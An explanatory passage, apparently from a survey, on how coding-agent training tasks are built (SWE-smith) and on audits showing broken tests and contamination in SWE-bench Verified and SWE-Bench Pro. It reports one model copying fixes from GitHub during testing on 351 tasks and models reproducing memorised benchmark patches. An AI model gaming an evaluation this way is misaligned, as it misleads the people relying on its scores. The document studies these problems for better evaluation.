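1. **Install.** An agent installed a recent version of each project and ran its tests. The team checked the installation and kept projects in which more than 80% of the tests passed.
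2. **Insert.** The team created faulty versions of the code by five methods.
3. **Test.** They kept a faulty version only if it broke at least one test that had passed before.
4. **Describe.** A model saw the bug, one failing test and the test output, and wrote an issue in the style of those on GitHub.

The third step reverses the usual execution filter by keeping only candidates that fail the project's tests, so it also discards any bug those tests don't cover.

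| How the team made the bug | Candidates that broke a test | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| A model added a mistake to a function | 56.0% | 17,887 |
| A program altered the code, for example by removing a loop | 40.2% | 15,641 |
| A program combined several bugs | 96.9% | 10,092 |
| A model rewrote a function from its header and description | 35.0% | 4,173 |
| A model undid an earlier pull request | 33.8% | 2,344 |

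The team then had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 8,686 of the 50,137 tasks, some of them several times. It succeeded in 36% of attempts, which gave 6,457 records of successful repairs. Yang and colleagues found, as earlier work had, that repeated solutions to easy tasks made a trained model worse. They therefore kept at most three records per bug, which left 5,016. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on these raised its score by 33.4 points, to 40.2%, on SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 SWE-bench tasks. This was the best result for an open model at the time, though Claude scored 58.2%.

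The most productive method, asking a model to add mistakes, made the least useful bugs for training. A smaller model scored 5.7% when the team trained it on 507 repairs of these bugs, and between 8.6% and 9.2% when they trained it on the same number from each of the other three methods. The standard errors are 1.5 to 1.8 points, so the scores don't reliably rank those three.

### Keeping whole projects apart

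Yang and colleagues took their bugs from 128 projects and excluded all 12 that appear in SWE-bench. This form of decontamination needs no similarity score. In another experiment, they inserted bugs into SymPy, a mathematics library and one of the 12, and trained the 32-billion-parameter model further on 700 repairs. Its score on 22 SymPy tasks from later than the version they used rose from 33.3% to 42.4%, or about two tasks. Training a smaller model on SymPy repairs instead of repairs from 100 other projects raised its score by a similar amount. The models seem to have benefited from training on the same project. Comparing the bugs with the benchmark's patches would probably have found nothing to remove, because the bugs were newly made.

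Separating projects doesn't remove all overlap, because developers copy code between projects, as the near-copies left in Java-Large showed. The rule in *SWE-smith* also applies only to the fine-tuning data. Qwen's original training data very probably included Django and SymPy, in versions that already contained many of the fixes.

Later work returned to real issues on a larger scale. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) reports that training on them raised a Qwen model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 22.0% to 64.0%. In a controlled comparison, training on SWE-smith data gave slightly worse results than training on the much smaller SWE-Gym. The paper concludes that real data is inherently more effective, but SWE-bench Verified also consists of real issues, so real training tasks may help partly because they resemble the test.

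### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. Three software engineers had reviewed each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, and the company left out those with unclear descriptions or unfair tests. In February 2026 it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and asked other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: many of the tests reject correct patches, and some of the tasks had appeared in models' training data.

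The audit of the tests covered 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they reported. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required a particular implementation, and in 18.8% they checked for functions that the description didn't mention. Another 5.1% had other problems.

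For example, one issue asks pylint, a tool that checks Python code, to show type hints in its diagrams. The test file begins by importing a function that the original developers happened to create:

```python
from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node
```

The issue never mentions `get_annotation`. A correct patch that gives this function another name, or works without it, fails with an import error before any test runs.

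Since the audited tasks were the hardest, the rate of 59.4% doesn't apply to the other 362. But about 82 of the audited tasks were flawed, which is 16% of the benchmark. A model that failed all of them could score at most 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%.

### What the models reproduced

OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a new Django parameter, `edit_only`, which the issue didn't explicitly ask for. The parameter appeared in the model's written reasoning, along with a guess that Django had added it around version 4.1 or 4.2.

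To look for more cases, OpenAI had GPT-5 prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 had the task's identifier, description, original patch and tests, and could change its approach over 15 turns. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task the answer contained. In cases rated as strong contamination, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given too much away. People reviewed the published examples.

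The clearest of those examples comes from Gemini. Given only the identifier of the Django username task, it reproduced both changes from `$` to `\Z`, with the right file and line numbers. Claude quoted code that a fix to Astropy, an astronomy library, had removed, along with the comment above it. This is weaker evidence because the prompt had described the change, and Claude could have learned the deleted code from an ordinary copy of Astropy from before the fix.

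GPT-5.2 saw part of an issue saying that Django shouldn't query its database when the username is missing. It wrote the same condition as the original patch, including a check for a missing password that the excerpt didn't mention. OpenAI describes this as the exact patch, but the model put the condition a few lines too early. Its version would return before Django could look for the username under another field name, so some valid logins would fail.

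OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks each model could reproduce, or describe a control test on fixes from outside the benchmark. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) cites a study in which models reproduced SWE-bench patches far more often than similar code from elsewhere. Prathifkumar (2025) found that Claude models did three times better on SWE-bench Verified than on comparable benchmarks, and six times better at naming the files to edit from the issue text alone. Some of that advantage may come from knowing famous projects well rather than from having seen the particular tasks.

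This evidence shows that leading models had seen benchmark material, but not that the material came from synthetic data. OpenAI didn't search any model's training data, and the models could have seen the material in the projects, their release notes or discussions of them, which are all public. A teacher model that had memorised a fix could pass it on in generated examples, but nothing in the audit suggests that this happened.

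### The second withdrawal

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. Its public part has 731 tasks from 11 projects, with longer descriptions and larger changes. The same kind of probing had found fewer and milder signs of contamination there, and no model had reproduced a complete patch word for word.

The recommendation lasted five months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of all 731 tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 as possibly broken. Agents then examined these in the project's own environment, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and their review found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI therefore estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. The true share could be higher, because neither review covered the tasks the filter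 had passed.

Some faults lower scores, such as tests that are too strict or requirements missing from the prompt. Weak tests raise scores by accepting incomplete patches, and engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks. Contamination was not a reason for withdrawing the recommendation.

### When a faulty test rewards memory

Bad tests and contamination are separate problems, but a test that requires an unstated name gives an advantage to any model that remembers the original code. *What the Specification Did Not Say* (Ding, 2026) examined SWE-Milestone, a benchmark with 98 graded milestones, and found that 25 of them had at least one test that depended on a name or file path that the description didn't state and an agent couldn't infer. Groups of tests that compile together failed in 80.6% of runs if they had such a dependency, compared with 48.4% for comparable groups without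 one.

Harder tasks might have more hidden names, so Ding also tested the effect of hidden names directly. Removing a single hidden name from the reference solution stopped the tests from compiling in 126 of 128 cases. The affected tests favoured agents that reproduced names from the original project, although removing these tests left the leaderboard's overall ranking largely unchanged.

A simple calculation separates the two effects. Suppose a model fixes the reported problem with probability c, and a share u of the tasks also require a hidden detail. If a correct fix matches that detail with probability g, then

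reported score = c × [1 − u(1 − g)]

Take u = 25%. Model A is better at fixing problems, but model B remembers more of the original projects.

| | Fixes the problem | Matches the hidden detail | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 20% | 64.0% |
| Model B | 75% | 70% | 69.4% |

Model B ranks first because of memorization, but both models' scores are too low. Repairing the tests would give the correct scores of 80% for A and 75% for B. Removing the effect of B's memorization without repairing the tests would lower its score to 60%, which would correct the ranking but leave both scores too low. If B has also memorized some of the fixes, its 75% is inflated too, and better tests can't correct that.

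*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) used two language models to flag tasks whose tests would reject some reasonable fixes. Both models flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% in SWE-Bench Pro. The 30 best submissions to SWE-bench Verified solved, on average, 31% of its flagged tasks and 88% of the others.

When a model loosened the flagged tests, 61% of 2,186 patches that had failed now passed. Some of those patches may be wrong, since 29% of failed patches also passed when the model had to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged. The results also don't show how agents passed the original versions of the flagged tests. Aggarwal and Hu point out that the agents could have guessed the missing details, inferred them from the project or remembered them.

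*BenchChecker* (2026) recalculated scores without the tasks it identified as contaminated. The ten best submissions to SWE-bench Verified lost up to 11.8% of their score. On Multi-SWE-bench, which covers other programming languages, the loss reached 55.9%. On SWE-bench Verified, the loss was below 10% for tasks that take up to an hour and above 20% for those that take one to four hours, as one would expect if memory helps most where a model would otherwise fail. This pattern fits less well with the explanation that contaminated tasks are easier, as the matched tasks in phi-1's exercises probably were.

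More direct evidence of remembered test details is still rare. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes a music task whose hidden test checks four vocal ranges that are not in the instructions. When asked to list the task's instructions, Kimi K3.1 Pro included all four ranges. This looks like recall of the test, though vocal ranges are also standard textbook material.

### The same fault in training tasks

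Overly strict tests also affect training data, as wrong model-written tests do for contest problems. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) audited 2,265 SWE-Gym tasks. When a test looked too strict, coding agents wrote a different patch that followed the description, then ran the tests on it. The tests in 1,091 tasks (48%) rejected a valid patch. Agents from two model families both confirmed the fault in 963 of those tasks.

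An execution filter on such tasks keeps repairs that match the original developers' choices and discards other correct ones. If a teacher model succeeds by remembering those choices, its student trains on answers that the task description doesn't justify. SWE-smith probably has less of this problem because most of its bugs leave function names unchanged, so an agent seldom has to guess which names the tests call.

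### Repairing or replacing the benchmarks

Stating the missing requirement can repair such a task, but a long explanation can give away the solution. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) tested how much to reveal on 68 SWE-Bench Pro tasks whose tests relied on new names. GPT-5.6 Luna solved 55.9% without hints and 73.5% when told the names, locations and call formats that the tests needed. The names alone didn't help. Each figure comes from one run per task.

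*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. That is 66%, far more than OpenAI's 30%, but about half of the 480 had faults in the grading setup or environment. Unstated requirements, contradictions, leaked solutions and weak tests account for 212 tasks, or 29% of the 731. For each repaired instruction, an engineer who hadn't seen the original solution had to write a patch that passed the hidden tests.

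The team also blocked internet access during the test, because one model had copied fixes from GitHub on 351 tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks. A model can still reproduce a fix it saw in training. The best model now solves 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks, so the full set barely distinguishes the leading models.

Stricter tests can catch more wrong patches, but they can also reject correct ones. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, found that one in five accepted patches from the 30 best agents on SWE-bench Verified was wrong, and wrote stronger tests to reject them. But *TestJack* (2026) found that in 29 of 113 tasks from DeepSWE, a benchmark with newly written tasks, the reference solution did something that the prompt didn't ask for and most successful models left out. Stronger tests based on those solutions could reject patches that did everything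 the prompt asked.

OpenAI now favours new tasks that experienced developers write for the purpose. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* follows this approach, with 100 tasks and grading criteria written by experts. The team compared the tasks with 93 public benchmark datasets, and 76 of them remain private. Keeping tasks private reduces the risk of contamination but prevents outsiders from checking the tests. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that developers should publish an audit with every score, including scores on private benchmarks. OpenAI didn't publish its verdicts on individual tasks in either audit, so other researchers can't recalculate old scores using only the tasks it judged sound.
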